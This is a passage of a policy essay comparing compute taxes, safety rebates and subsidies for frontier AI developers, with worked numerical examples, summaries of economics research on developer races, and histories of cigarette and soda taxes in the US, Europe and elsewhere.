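In theory, the tax part doesn't have to fall on the harmful industry. An income tax that takes half of people's pay is equivalent to a tax that doubles the price of everything they buy. Fullerton points out in *Environmental tax policy using a two-part instrument* that a government can therefore set any one tax to zero if it adjusts the others. For example, it could keep a promise not to tax cigarettes by taxing all income and subsidising every good except cigarettes. Suppose the government takes half of a worker's $100 pay and then covers half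 the price of everything except cigarettes. The remaining $50 buys $100 worth of bread but only $50 worth of cigarettes, so the price of cigarettes has doubled relative to bread without a cigarette tax.

This is the strongest support for the fiscal half of Waldman's claim, since it means that general taxes and subsidies can reproduce any selective tax. But *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) shows that the government has to subsidise every clean good at the same rate. To reproduce a compute tax this way, a country would have to raise income tax and use the money to subsidise everything except frontier compute, from bread to bus fares. Paying developers for safety practices out of income tax is a different policy, because it doesn't make compute more expensive relative to other goods.

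Fullerton and Wolverton (2000) also write that if only one industry causes the pollution, the "deposit" belongs in a tax on that industry's output, not in the general income tax. Frontier AI is an extreme case of a single industry, so their advice favours a charge on developers.

They also saw the political attraction of hiding the tax two decades before Waldman wrote about it. In their 1997 paper, they suggest that a two-part instrument may be easier to enact than a Pigouvian tax. In their 2000 paper, they add that if the deposit is part of the income tax, people see only their total tax rate, and a subsidy may be the only visible pollution policy. Their examples include towns that use some of their sales tax to provide free kerbside collection of rubbish and recycling. In these towns, nearly every household both pays the tax and produces rubbish.

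### A levy with a safety rebate

The levy of 30 with a rebate of 12 is a two-part instrument that puts the deposit where Fullerton and Wolverton recommend. The government charges every unit of compute as if it were unsafe, then refunds part of the charge when the developer proves that it has adopted the practices. The developer pays 486 in total, which equals the harm it still does, so the scheme also avoids the entry problem that reduction payments create.

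Enforcement is easier when the developer has to provide the proof. Firms that pay a tax on the waste they report have a reason to dump it at night, but firms that have already paid a deposit don't if they can recover it only through proper disposal. Mining companies in some places pay a deposit before digging and recover it according to how much of the hazardous waste they clean up. Likewise, a developer that skipped its outside evaluations would lose the rebate even if no inspector noticed, though inspectors would still have to catch one that faked them. Fullerton and Wolverton give a similar warning about recycling, where a generous subsidy may lead people to steal waste from others or even create it.

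Christoph (2026) proposes a version with permits in the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and trade permits to use it. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so that those with stronger safeguards needed fewer permits for the same compute. Christoph compares this to bank regulation, where capital requirements depend on risk. In the example, the multiplier for safe compute would be 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6, so the developer would need 16.2 permits for 27 units. If the regulator issued exactly 16.2 permits and they traded competitively, the permit price would be 30 and the outcome would match the levy with rebate.

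The definition of a rebate affects what developers do to earn it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks as a design option, but warns that such credits make a tax more complex and easier to game as well as more precise. Its example is a credit for AI companies that pay the creators of their training data. Companies will favour a few large licensing deals if the credit depends on the total amount paid, and many small payments if it depends on the number of creators. A safety rebate based on spending would similarly encourage expensive practices, and one based on a list of practices would encourage the cheapest version that qualifies.

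The list also has to cover several kinds of harm. For an industry with more than one pollutant, Fullerton and Wolverton suggest basing the tax on the worst one, then refunding part of it for the others. A compute levy could similarly start from the harm expected without precautions, with separate rebates for security against theft, outside evaluation and monitoring. But a government can't list practices that nobody has invented. Fullerton and Wolverton note in their 2003 paper that a pollution tax rewards any future invention that reduces pollution, while a two-part instrument does so only if firms expect the government to add new technologies to the subsidy. This is a serious drawback for AI safety, because many of the methods that would matter most may not exist yet.

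The government could also return the remaining 486, as Canada and Sweden have done with charges on pollution. With only a few developers, splitting the money equally among them would weaken the incentives. Suppose three identical developers each receive a third of the revenue. A developer that pays 30 on an unsafe unit then gets 10 of it back, so the unit costs it 40 including rent. A safe unit costs 28 plus a net levy of 12, which is also 40. The developer therefore gains nothing by adopting the practices and uses 30 units whether it adopts them or not. With ten developers, each would get back only a tenth of its own payment, and the incentives would be nearly intact. The government could avoid the problem by returning the money to the public instead.

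A commenter on Waldman's post, T, asked why he opposed matching each subsidy with its own tax, since combining a soda tax with health care or a carbon tax with green energy might make both acceptable to the public. Nobody replied. The economic argument requires both a levy and a safety subsidy, but they don't have to be in the same law. A government could charge developers 30 in one budget and pay them 12 under a separate programme, with the same effect on compute and safety as a single law. But the charge would still be a selective tax on developers, so Waldman's political objection would still apply.

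### The cost of using payments alone

A government that wanted to avoid any visible tax on developers could reach the same result with payments alone, by combining the reduction payment, 30 × (40 − C), with the safety subsidy, 12 × C. A developer that adopts the practices would receive a lump sum of 1,200, less 18 for each unit of compute it uses. It would again use 27 units and make all of them safe, because another safe unit would cost it 20 in rent, 8 in safety and 18 in lost payments. This payment is the subsidy equivalent of the levy with rebate. It costs the treasury 714, while the levy collects 486, so the treasury is again 1,200 worse off than under the levy.

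Most taxes change behaviour, so raising that 1,200 does more than move wealth from taxpayers to the developer's owners. For example, someone who keeps less of each extra hour's pay may work fewer hours, and society loses the value of that work. The marginal cost of public funds is what society gives up when the government raises one more unit of revenue, counting both the revenue itself and this loss. Fullerton and Wolverton define it as the dollar cost to households of a dollar of public spending. At an illustrative value of 1.3, each unit that a policy costs the treasury costs society a further 0.3, and each unit it brings in saves society 0.3 by allowing the government to cut other taxes.

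| Policy | Treasury | Net social value if revenue is costless | Net social value at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Safety subsidy of 12 a unit | −504 | 504 | 353 |
| Fixed grant for safety practices | −304 | 648 | 557 |
| Legal requirement to adopt them | 0 | 648 | 648 |
| Flat compute tax of 30 | +750 | 625 | 850 |
| Levy of 30 with a rebate of 12 | +486 | 729 | 875 |
| Subsidy twin of the levy | −714 | 729 | 515 |

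When the marginal cost of public funds is 1.3, the twin costs society 360 more than the levy (0.3 times the gap of 1,200). The simple safety subsidy is then worse for society than no policy, as it is whenever the marginal cost is above about 1.2. The rebate's advantage over the flat tax shrinks from 104 to about 25, because the rebate reduces revenue from 750 to 486.

These figures count only the cost of raising the money. Parry (1998) argues in *A Second-Best Analysis of Environmental Subsidies* that studies limited to this cost can be highly misleading, because a subsidy also interacts with markets that the government already taxes. Parry and Oates (1998) explain in *Policy Analysis in a Second-Best World* that environmental measures raise prices, so wages buy less. If developers passed a compute levy on to their customers, it would discourage work further, on top of income tax, so the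 table makes the levy look somewhat too good. By the same reasoning, a subsidy that made AI services cheaper would let wages buy more, so the table probably makes the simple safety subsidy look too bad.

The interaction also affects the best rates. In Fullerton and Wolverton's main case, a government that needs money should divide both the corrective tax and the subsidy by the marginal cost of public funds, rather than raise the tax and cut the subsidy. The higher income tax already discourages consumption of every good, including the harmful one, so less correction is needed. The rule applies only roughly to the example, but a marginal cost of 1.3 would lower the levy from 30 to about 23 and the rebate from 12 to about 9. The rebate would still cover the 8 that the practices cost, and the developer would use about 29 units.

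The extra cost of 360 for the subsidy twin doesn't depend on these interactions. The developer faces the same price for another unit of compute under the twin as under the levy of 30 with its rebate, and would pass on the same increase to its customers. The two policies differ only in the lump sum of 1,200, which the government has to raise from other taxpayers.

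## Rival developers, and how well compute measures danger

The developer in the example has no rivals, and every unit of its compute does the same harm. Real developers race each other and may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The harm from a unit of compute also depends on who uses it, when and for what.

### Safety in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete to build a new AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance improves its chance of winning, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. Safety lowers the chance of a disaster. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and imposes a cost on every developer. Two equations describe what compute achieves:

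- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are the developer's productivity at each task, and α and β determine how quickly the results grow with compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds of not causing a disaster, so a developer with a safety of 4 has a 4 in 5 chance of not causing one.

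Compute costs the same whether it is used for safety or performance, so a compute tax also makes safety work more expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and more likely if it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α ÷ β is 1. Two developers each have a safety of 4, which gives each a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster and a 64 per cent chance that neither causes one. A tax leads both to halve their compute for each use. If θ is 2, safety rises to about 5.7 and the chance of avoiding disaster to 72 per cent. If θ is 0.5, safety falls to about 3.4 and the chance to 59 per cent, because the harm from doing less safety work outweighs the benefit of having weaker systems.

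A reduction payment would have the same effect as the tax, since the number of developers is fixed in this model. Both policies always reduced harm with a single developer and constant harm per unit, but could increase it in a race.

A government could instead make compute cheaper for one developer. A small discount may increase the risk, but with a large enough discount, a safe outcome becomes almost certain. The other developers can barely compete, so the favoured one no longer has to sacrifice safety to stay ahead and can use its cheap compute to make its system safe. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that wanted a more capable system for its own sake might still put performance first, even with no serious rival.

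A government that can afford only a modest subsidy has to decide which developer to help. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the laggard. A wider lead takes pressure off the leader, while helping the laggard narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners. At still higher values of θ, subsidising neither is best.

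When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap between them mainly leads the laggard to invest less in it. Helping the laggard can then be better if either developer could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, helping the leader is better even when θ is zero.

Favouring the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either, because a rival may take more risks to keep up. Doing so is clearly better only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve.

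Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, developers compete once, use a single input and cannot enter or leave the race. Researchers also know much less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does, so it is hard to say which side of the dividing line real developers are on. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that simply changing the price of compute does not look especially promising. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better, and a levy with a safety rebate is one way to provide it.

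### Penalties and rewards between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards. In its model, pairs of developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. A developer can work safely, which costs money, or skip precautions and move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

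Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any incentive. If it is below about 33 per cent, they skip precautions and are better off as a group for doing so. That lower threshold is one in three because the extra speed and the risk cancel out there (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but skipping precautions spreads because developers who do it win races against safe rivals.

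A safe developer can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities. It can also reward another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff that speed it up. Either action slows the developer that takes it. At intermediate levels of risk, penalties usually prevent unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards. When the risk is low, however, very effective penalties, unlike rewards, suppress risk-taking that would have benefited developers as a group. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and penalties potentially stronger when it is clearly high.

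The model has no government or treasury, although Jensen and colleagues describe this work as a study of government taxes and subsidies. Rival developers impose the penalties and rewards, which change developers' speed instead of transferring money. The model therefore can't show that firms would respond differently to a tax and an equal subsidy. It also counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer. If it included harm to third parties, the risk at which skipping precautions stops being worthwhile would fall below 33 per cent, and penalties would be excessive in fewer cases.

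Han's group later studied penalties that apply only to developers that have promised to work safely. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that these penalties reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking when the risk is low. A safety subsidy that developers had to repay if they broke their commitments would work similarly.

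### How much harm a unit of compute does

Governments already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. EU law, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Such a threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, whereas a tax also has to match the amount of harm.

Researchers disagree even about thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off: training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, while data on how people use a model may be a better guide but is harder to collect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a pragmatic, indirect measure, partly because tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways a model could fail. Neither position implies that harm rises in proportion to compute.

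The first model to reach a new level of capability may do far more harm than later ones, because it exposes the public to dangers that no existing model poses and competitors can learn from it what works. Suppose the first model does 1,200 of harm and a later copy does 300, and each takes 25 units of compute to train. Both developers pay 750 in tax, which is 450 too little for the leader and 450 too much for the follower. A reduction payment gets the incentives wrong in the same way. The government could charge more for models that go beyond the best existing one, but it would have to keep updating its definition of the frontier.

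The leader's extra harm may not last long, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. If a competitor would have reached the same level four months later, the leader has only brought the harm forward by that much. An equally capable open-weight model could do more harm than the leader's closed model if users removed its safeguards.

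### Less compute for the same capability

Harm per unit of compute also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times, and its author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks quickly become too easy to be useful for tracking long-term progress.

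The table starts with a model that takes 25 units to train today and does 750 of harm, and shows what could change if a developer trained an equally dangerous one a year later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed | Tax at 30 a unit | Payment below a baseline of 40 | Tax rate needed to raise 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 750 | 450 | 30 |
| 2 times | 12.5 | 375 | 825 | 60 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 75 | 1,125 | 300 |
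| 50 times | 0.5 | 15 | 1,185 | 1,500 |

With a tenfold gain, the treasury collects 675 less under the tax, or pays 675 more under the subsidy, for an equally dangerous model. To offset the gain, the government would have to raise the rate tenfold in a year, without knowing whether the right multiple was 2 or 50.

Leading developers would probably use the savings to train stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year, so tax revenue from the leaders might rise. Followers would benefit more as the tax erodes, because they could reach last year's frontier and pay very little. A compute tax or reduction payment also rewards inventing more efficient training methods, which leave a model just as dangerous and let more people build one.

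The averages may overstate how easily small developers can escape a tax. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important innovations save more compute at larger scales. In its experiments, an older network design needed about 6 times as much compute as a modern one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 30 times that scale. But these experiments leave out improvements in training data, and imitating an existing model can take very little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

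### Compute outside the final training run

A tax on final training runs would miss most of the compute that goes into developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

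If the tax applies only to the final training run, a developer could cut its tax bill by doing more preparatory work and making that run shorter. The final run is already an unreliable guide to total effort. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, but probably more over its whole development. Some proposals would therefore tax all research compute.

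Developers can also shift compute from training to use, since a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds count training compute and impose no duties based on the compute that models use afterwards. It cites research on four ways to reach frontier capability without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model the developer already has, or using more compute when the model runs. Developers could use the same methods to reduce their tax bills.

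It is unclear how compute is divided between training models and running them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of four units for running models to one for training. But Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, based on press reports, are $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for running models.

The government could tax use as well, but a badly designed tax might make things worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, criticises a proposed tax on each request that software sends to a language model. He argues that developers would respond by training the most powerful model possible, so that each request was worth the tax. He would mainly tax training runs, at a rate that rises with their size, and make any additional tax on use proportional to compute.

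A tax on all AI compute would be harder to avoid by moving work around, but it would also fall on many users other than frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Running a model is also harder to monitor than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run.

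### Safety that developers would have provided anyway

A safety subsidy pays for practices, so the government has to know what those practices achieve. An inspector can confirm that an outside evaluation took place or that a company keeps its model on secure servers. Confirming that these steps reduced expected harm from 30 to 18 a unit is much harder. A developer paid for passing known tests may also train its model to pass them without making it safer in other situations.

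Even if the practices work, the developer might have adopted them without the subsidy, in which case policy analysts would say the payment was not "additional". The developer may fear lawsuits or want to reassure customers, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, developers invest in safety because a disaster would hurt them too.

In the running example, a developer that adopted the practices at its own expense would do 648 of harm. The safety subsidy of 12 a unit would raise that to 756 and leave society 144 worse off than with no subsidy. Society gains 104 when a developer adopts the practices only because of the subsidy. Among ten identical developers, the subsidy therefore does more harm than good if five or more would have adopted the practices anyway, even before counting the cost of raising the money.

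A fixed grant and the levy with rebate both avoid this extra harm, though under the grant the treasury may still pay for nothing.

Developers can also relabel ordinary spending as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell, and a company would protect a valuable model from theft even without a subsidy. Under a 25 per cent tax credit, a developer that relabelled 400 units of existing spending as safety would collect 100 without doing any more safety work. Compute is especially easy to relabel because the same chips can be used for safety work or ordinary development. Taxes have a similar weakness, since a developer can call training "research" if the government taxes only training.

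### Who comes forward and who hides

Subsidies have an advantage in enforcement. People who want a subsidy have to come to the government and ask for it, while people who owe a tax may hide what they are doing. If enforcement were all that mattered, governments might be expected to subsidise more things than they tax, but broad income and sales taxes cover far more than most direct subsidies do. (Tax credits and exemptions, which work like subsidies, make the comparison less clear.)

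For now, frontier training is hard to hide. Barnett writes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling, training spread across many small sites and further gains in efficiency could all make training easier to hide. Developers could also train in a country that does not collect the tax.

A reduction payment loses much of the enforcement advantage. The developer comes forward to claim it, but has to prove that it did not use more compute somewhere else. A company that secretly trains abroad gains 30 for each hidden unit, whether it is avoiding the tax or claiming the payment. An inspector can examine an evaluation but not the absence of a training run, which is a practical reason for Waldman's advice to reward an action instead of an abstention.

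A safety subsidy keeps more of the advantage, but the developers that claim it may be those that least need persuading, because careful developers already meet most of the conditions and can earn the money with little effort. A developer that finds the practices expensive or doesn't want inspectors can decline, and the government may learn nothing about it. With a tax, the authorities have to look for every large developer, including those that would rather not be found.

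### Which problems each policy has

| Problem | Compute tax | Reduction payment | Safety subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the price of compute makes a race riskier | If θ is low | If θ is low | If θ is high and the subsidy is per unit |
| Efficiency gains separate compute from harm | Yes | Yes | Only if the subsidy is per unit |
| Developers move work to compute the policy doesn't count | Yes | Yes | Only if the subsidy is per unit |
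| Developers hide compute | Yes | Yes | Not to obtain a fixed grant |
| The government pays for what would have happened anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| The government must judge whether practices reduce harm | No | No | Yes |

A reduction payment and a tax count the same units of compute, so the weak link between compute and harm is no reason to choose the payment over the tax. It is a reason to pay for safety practices, provided that officials can judge those practices better than they can estimate the harm from a unit of compute. A levy with a safety rebate requires officials to do both. Its advantage over a subsidy alone is that if officials misjudge which developers needed persuading, the treasury loses some revenue but the mistake does not encourage developers to use more compute.

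## Taxes on cigarettes and on sugary drinks

The history of cigarette and soft drink taxes can be used to test Waldman's political claim. Governments impose both partly for health reasons, but people judge smokers far more harshly than soda drinkers. In his Interfluidity post, Waldman puts soda taxes near the limit of what voters will accept.

Neither tax is purely Pigouvian. Smokers and soda drinkers impose costs on others, for example through public spending on health care, but they do much of the harm to themselves. In *Sin Taxes*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) call self-inflicted harm an "internality" when it results from mistaken beliefs or lapses of self-control. Counting both kinds of harm, they estimate that the best US tax on sugary drinks is 1 to 2 cents per fluid ounce (about 30 millilitres). American cities that tax these drinks charge about that much, so it is unlikely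 that voters turned against such a tax because its rate far exceeded the harm.

### Cigarettes

American governments taxed cigarettes long before they tried to stop people smoking. In the mid-1950s, the federal tax of 8 cents a pack made up about a third of the price, and more than 40 per cent of adults smoked. Some people already disapproved. Hoffer, Shughart and Thomas (2014), in *Sin Taxes and Sindustry*, mention the old nickname "coffin nails" and early twentieth-century attempts to ban smoking. But the tax survived without wide agreement that smokers were doing wrong.

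In 1964, the US surgeon general called smoking a hazard that warranted "remedial action". Hoffer and colleagues, who are critical of sin taxes, say the aim of such taxes shifted in that decade from raising revenue to changing behaviour. At first, the concern was that smokers were harming themselves. Second-hand smoke and the public cost of treating smokers became policy concerns only in the late 1980s.

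The table compares the federal tax with the share of adults who smoked, according to federal health surveys.

| Year | Federal tax per pack | Tax in 2022 prices | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $0.08 | $0.74 | 42% |
| 1980 | $0.08 | $0.28 | 33% |
| 1993 | $0.24 | $0.49 | 25% |
| 2009 | $1.01 | $1.38 | 21% |
| 2022 | $1.01 | $1.01 | 12% |

Between 1965 and 1980, inflation cut the real value of the federal tax by more than 60 per cent, yet smoking fell by about a fifth. State taxes, which the table leaves out, may have contributed to that fall. Growing disapproval of smoking did not stop inflation from eroding the federal tax in the 1970s, and Congress did not raise it above its 1965 real value until 2009, when only one adult in five smoked. The tax therefore began as a modest one before smoking was condemned, and became high only after both condemnation and a long fall in smoking.

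Condemnation of smoking grew as the number of smokers fell, so American history can't show which of the two made high taxes possible. A comparison with alcohol helps a little. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2009), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, report that in the early 2000s excise duty made up about 60 per cent of the price of the most popular cigarettes in the 15 countries then in the European Union. In nine of those countries, they report, it made up 39 per cent of the price of spirits, 19 per cent for beer and 14 per cent for wine. In most EU countries 20 to 30 per cent of people smoked, whereas about 85 per cent of European adults drank alcohol. Waldman also counts drinking as a vice, but most voters pay a tax on alcohol.

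In Haavio and Kotakorpi's model, a majority could support a heavy tax without any moral judgment. People vote on the tax rate, and the government shares out the revenue equally. If a product is so harmful that the median voter doesn't use it, the tax costs that voter nothing, so that voter prefers the rate that raises the most money. Some users may also vote for a tax because they want help to consume less in future, without thinking that they deserve punishment.

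### Cook County's four months

In November 2016, the board of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, approved a tax of one cent an ounce on sweetened drinks. The vote was 9–8, with the board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, breaking the tie, according to Fortune (2016). Legal challenges delayed the start until 2 August 2017. In October the board voted 15–2 to repeal the tax, and it ended on 1 December. *Philly should follow Cook County's lead in repealing beverage tax* (2017), an opinion article against such taxes in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that seven commissioners had changed sides.

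Cook County told buyers in its official guidance, *Sweetened Beverage Tax*, that they would bear the cost. Some shops put up signs warning that the tax added $1.44 to a 12-pack and urging customers to complain to their commissioner (Associated Press, *County officials vote to repeal Chicago-area soda tax*). Powell and Leider (2020) found in *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold Following the Implementation* that the average price rose by about a third, from 3.5 to 4.7 cents an ounce.

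Some customers avoided Cook County's tax on sweetened drinks by shopping elsewhere. *The Impact of a Sweetened Beverage Tax on Beverage Volume Sold* (2020) compares the county with St Louis, which had no such tax. Sales of taxed drinks fell by 27 per cent in the county, or by 21 per cent after counting extra sales within two miles of its border, so cross-border shopping offset just over a fifth of the fall.

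The health argument for Cook County's sweetened drinks tax was weak because the tax also covered diet drinks, whose sales fell by 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for sugary drinks. A tax on the sugar itself would have fitted the health argument better. The county also needed money. The tax raised $61.6 million, of which 27 per cent went to the county's health fund and the rest to its general fund (Powell and Leider, 2021, *The Cook County, Illinois, Sweetened Beverage Tax*).

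For *The Sweetened Beverage Tax in Cook County, Illinois*, Chriqui, Sansone and Powell (2020) studied 321 documents and interviewed people involved. They blame the tax's failure on mixed messages about its purpose, confusion when it began, hostile media coverage and supporters who did not treat it as a political campaign. Powell and Leider add that residents were tired of new taxes and distrusted local government.

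Both sides spent heavily on the campaign. MediaPost's *Big Soda Wins Big as Chicago Kills Soda Tax* cites Chicago Tribune figures showing that an industry-funded group spent more than $3.2 million on advertising. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, reportedly spent more than $10 million supporting the tax. Madsen (2020), in *Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*, nevertheless says that opponents outspent supporters. The totals are hard to establish because, as CSPI's *Big Soda vs. Public Health* (2017) notes, the county did not require campaigners to report advertising as lobbying.

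Bloomberg's advertisements may have backfired. Governing quotes a resident, Robert Ellis, who told commissioners, "I don't need some Gotham City billionaire telling me how to live my life". His anger is close to what Waldman predicts, but others may have disliked paying more. Snack and Bakery, a trade magazine, reports a poll in which 86 per cent of respondents wanted repeal, but the poll does not show which motive they had. Repeal left a budget gap of about $200 million, and Associated Press (2017) reports that the next budget included about 300 job cuts.

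### Can a tax create condemnation?

Researchers found no sign that Cook County's tax on sweetened drinks turned people against them. A government might hope that a tax will eventually produce the disapproval it needs by signalling that a product is harmful. Powell and Leider (2020) found that sales returned to their earlier level after repeal, although new habits could have outlasted the higher prices. A study of 1,311 households, summarised in NBER's *Consumer Response to a Tax on Sweetened Beverages* (2025), found that announcing the tax did not change what people bought, and that purchases fell by 22.5 per cent while it was in force and then returned to normal.

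Four months is a short time to change a habit, and purchases are only an indirect measure of opinion. The health campaign also started late. By contrast, Powell and Leider cite research showing that sales of sugary drinks on a university campus in Berkeley, California, fell after voters approved a tax but before anyone paid it. A public campaign may therefore change behaviour even where a tax alone does not. Some experiments with fines suggest that a charge could also weaken a norm.

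Cigarettes aren't a clear case of a tax creating condemnation either. Americans had paid tax on them for about a century before 1964, and the medical evidence better explains the later change in opinion.

### Repeals outside Chicago

Denmark began taxing saturated fat in October 2011, at 16 kroner (about $3) a kilogram. Producers and importers paid the tax on foods such as butter, cheese and meat, and shoppers paid higher prices. The government abolished it from January 2013, after 15 months, citing the cost of food, the administrative burden and Danes shopping in Germany and Sweden. It recovered some of the revenue through income tax, replacing a selective tax with a general one, much as Waldman would advise.

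Few Danes thought it wrong to eat butter, so the repeal fits his theory. It also fits the simpler explanation that nearly everyone paid the tax and many could drive to a cheaper shop. Denmark's soft-drink tax is harder for his theory to explain. Soft drinks were a respectable pleasure too, yet the country taxed them for about eighty years, from the 1930s until 2014, when it repealed the tax two years after an increase.

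Washington State's soft-drink tax lasted five months in 2010. Madsen reports that it raised prices by 6 per cent and that voters repealed it through a ballot measure the drinks industry sponsored.

Israel dropped its drinks tax after about a year, when a new government took office. Many members of the ultra-Orthodox community, who buy a lot of sweet drinks, believed the tax was aimed at them. The community also had allies in the new government. *Israel's repeal of a sweet beverages tax harms public health* advises governments to show that such a tax doesn't target particular communities, and to spend the revenue on health programmes for those who drink the most.

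### The soda taxes that survived

Eight American cities and counties introduced drinks taxes between 2015 and 2018. Only Cook County has repealed its tax. *Impact of sugary drink taxes on beverage calories purchased*, published in April 2026, puts current rates at one to two cents an ounce. Voters in Santa Cruz, California, approved another tax in 2024. The Navajo Nation, a Native American territory in the south-west, renewed its 2014 tax in 2020, according to *How have media campaigns been used*.

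| Tax | Who pays the government | Main use of the revenue | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County, drinks | Buyers, through distributors | County budget | 4 months |
| Washington State, soft drinks | Distributors | State budget | 5 months |
| Denmark, saturated fat | Producers and importers | National budget | 15 months |
| Mexico, sugary drinks | Producers and importers | National budget | Since 2014 |
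| Berkeley, sugary drinks | Distributors | Health programmes | Since 2015 |
| Philadelphia, drinks | Distributors | Pre-kindergarten classes | Since 2017 |
| United Kingdom, sugary drinks | Producers and importers | National budget | Since 2018 |

Mexico's Congress voted in 2025 to nearly double its tax rate on sugary drinks. Britain left its rates unchanged in cash terms until 2025, then began raising them to make up for inflation. Berkeley's voters made their tax permanent in 2024.

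Madsen counts four states, including California and Washington, that barred new local drinks taxes after the industry promised voters and legislators affordable groceries. Cities that already had a tax kept it, but their neighbours could no longer introduce one.

### Who sees the bill

According to Madsen, Cook County had the only local soda tax in the United States that buyers paid directly. State law prevented the county from taxing distributors. Elsewhere, distributors pay the tax and then raise their prices, so it doesn't appear separately on receipts.

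Britain's levy is even less visible to shoppers because it depends on sugar content, so producers can avoid it by changing their recipes. People who never pay the tax have little reason to resent it. *Effectiveness and Policy Determinants of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes* reports that one year after the levy began, people were buying as much soft drink as before, but it contained 10 per cent less sugar. Portugal taxed drinks with more than 80 grams of sugar a litre at about twice the rate of less sugary drinks, whose market share rose by more than 60 per cent in 2017.

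British newspapers had also prepared the public. Powell and Leider (2020) cite an analysis of 374 articles from 2014, 81 per cent of which said that sugary drinks were bad for health. This is evidence of wide agreement that the drinks were harmful, but not of a moral consensus.

Washington State taxed distributors and Denmark taxed producers and importers, but both taxes were repealed even though shoppers did not pay them directly. A compute tax would also reach the public indirectly, through the price of AI services. It would therefore avoid Cook County's mistake of charging shoppers directly, but it might still face a campaign like the one that defeated Washington's tax.

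### Avoidance and campaign money

Philadelphia's tax covers a smaller area than Cook County's and, at 1.5 cents an ounce, has a higher rate, so shoppers should have found it easier to avoid and had more reason to. *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing* lists Philadelphia and Oakland among the cities where researchers saw moderate cross-border shopping, but both cities kept their taxes.

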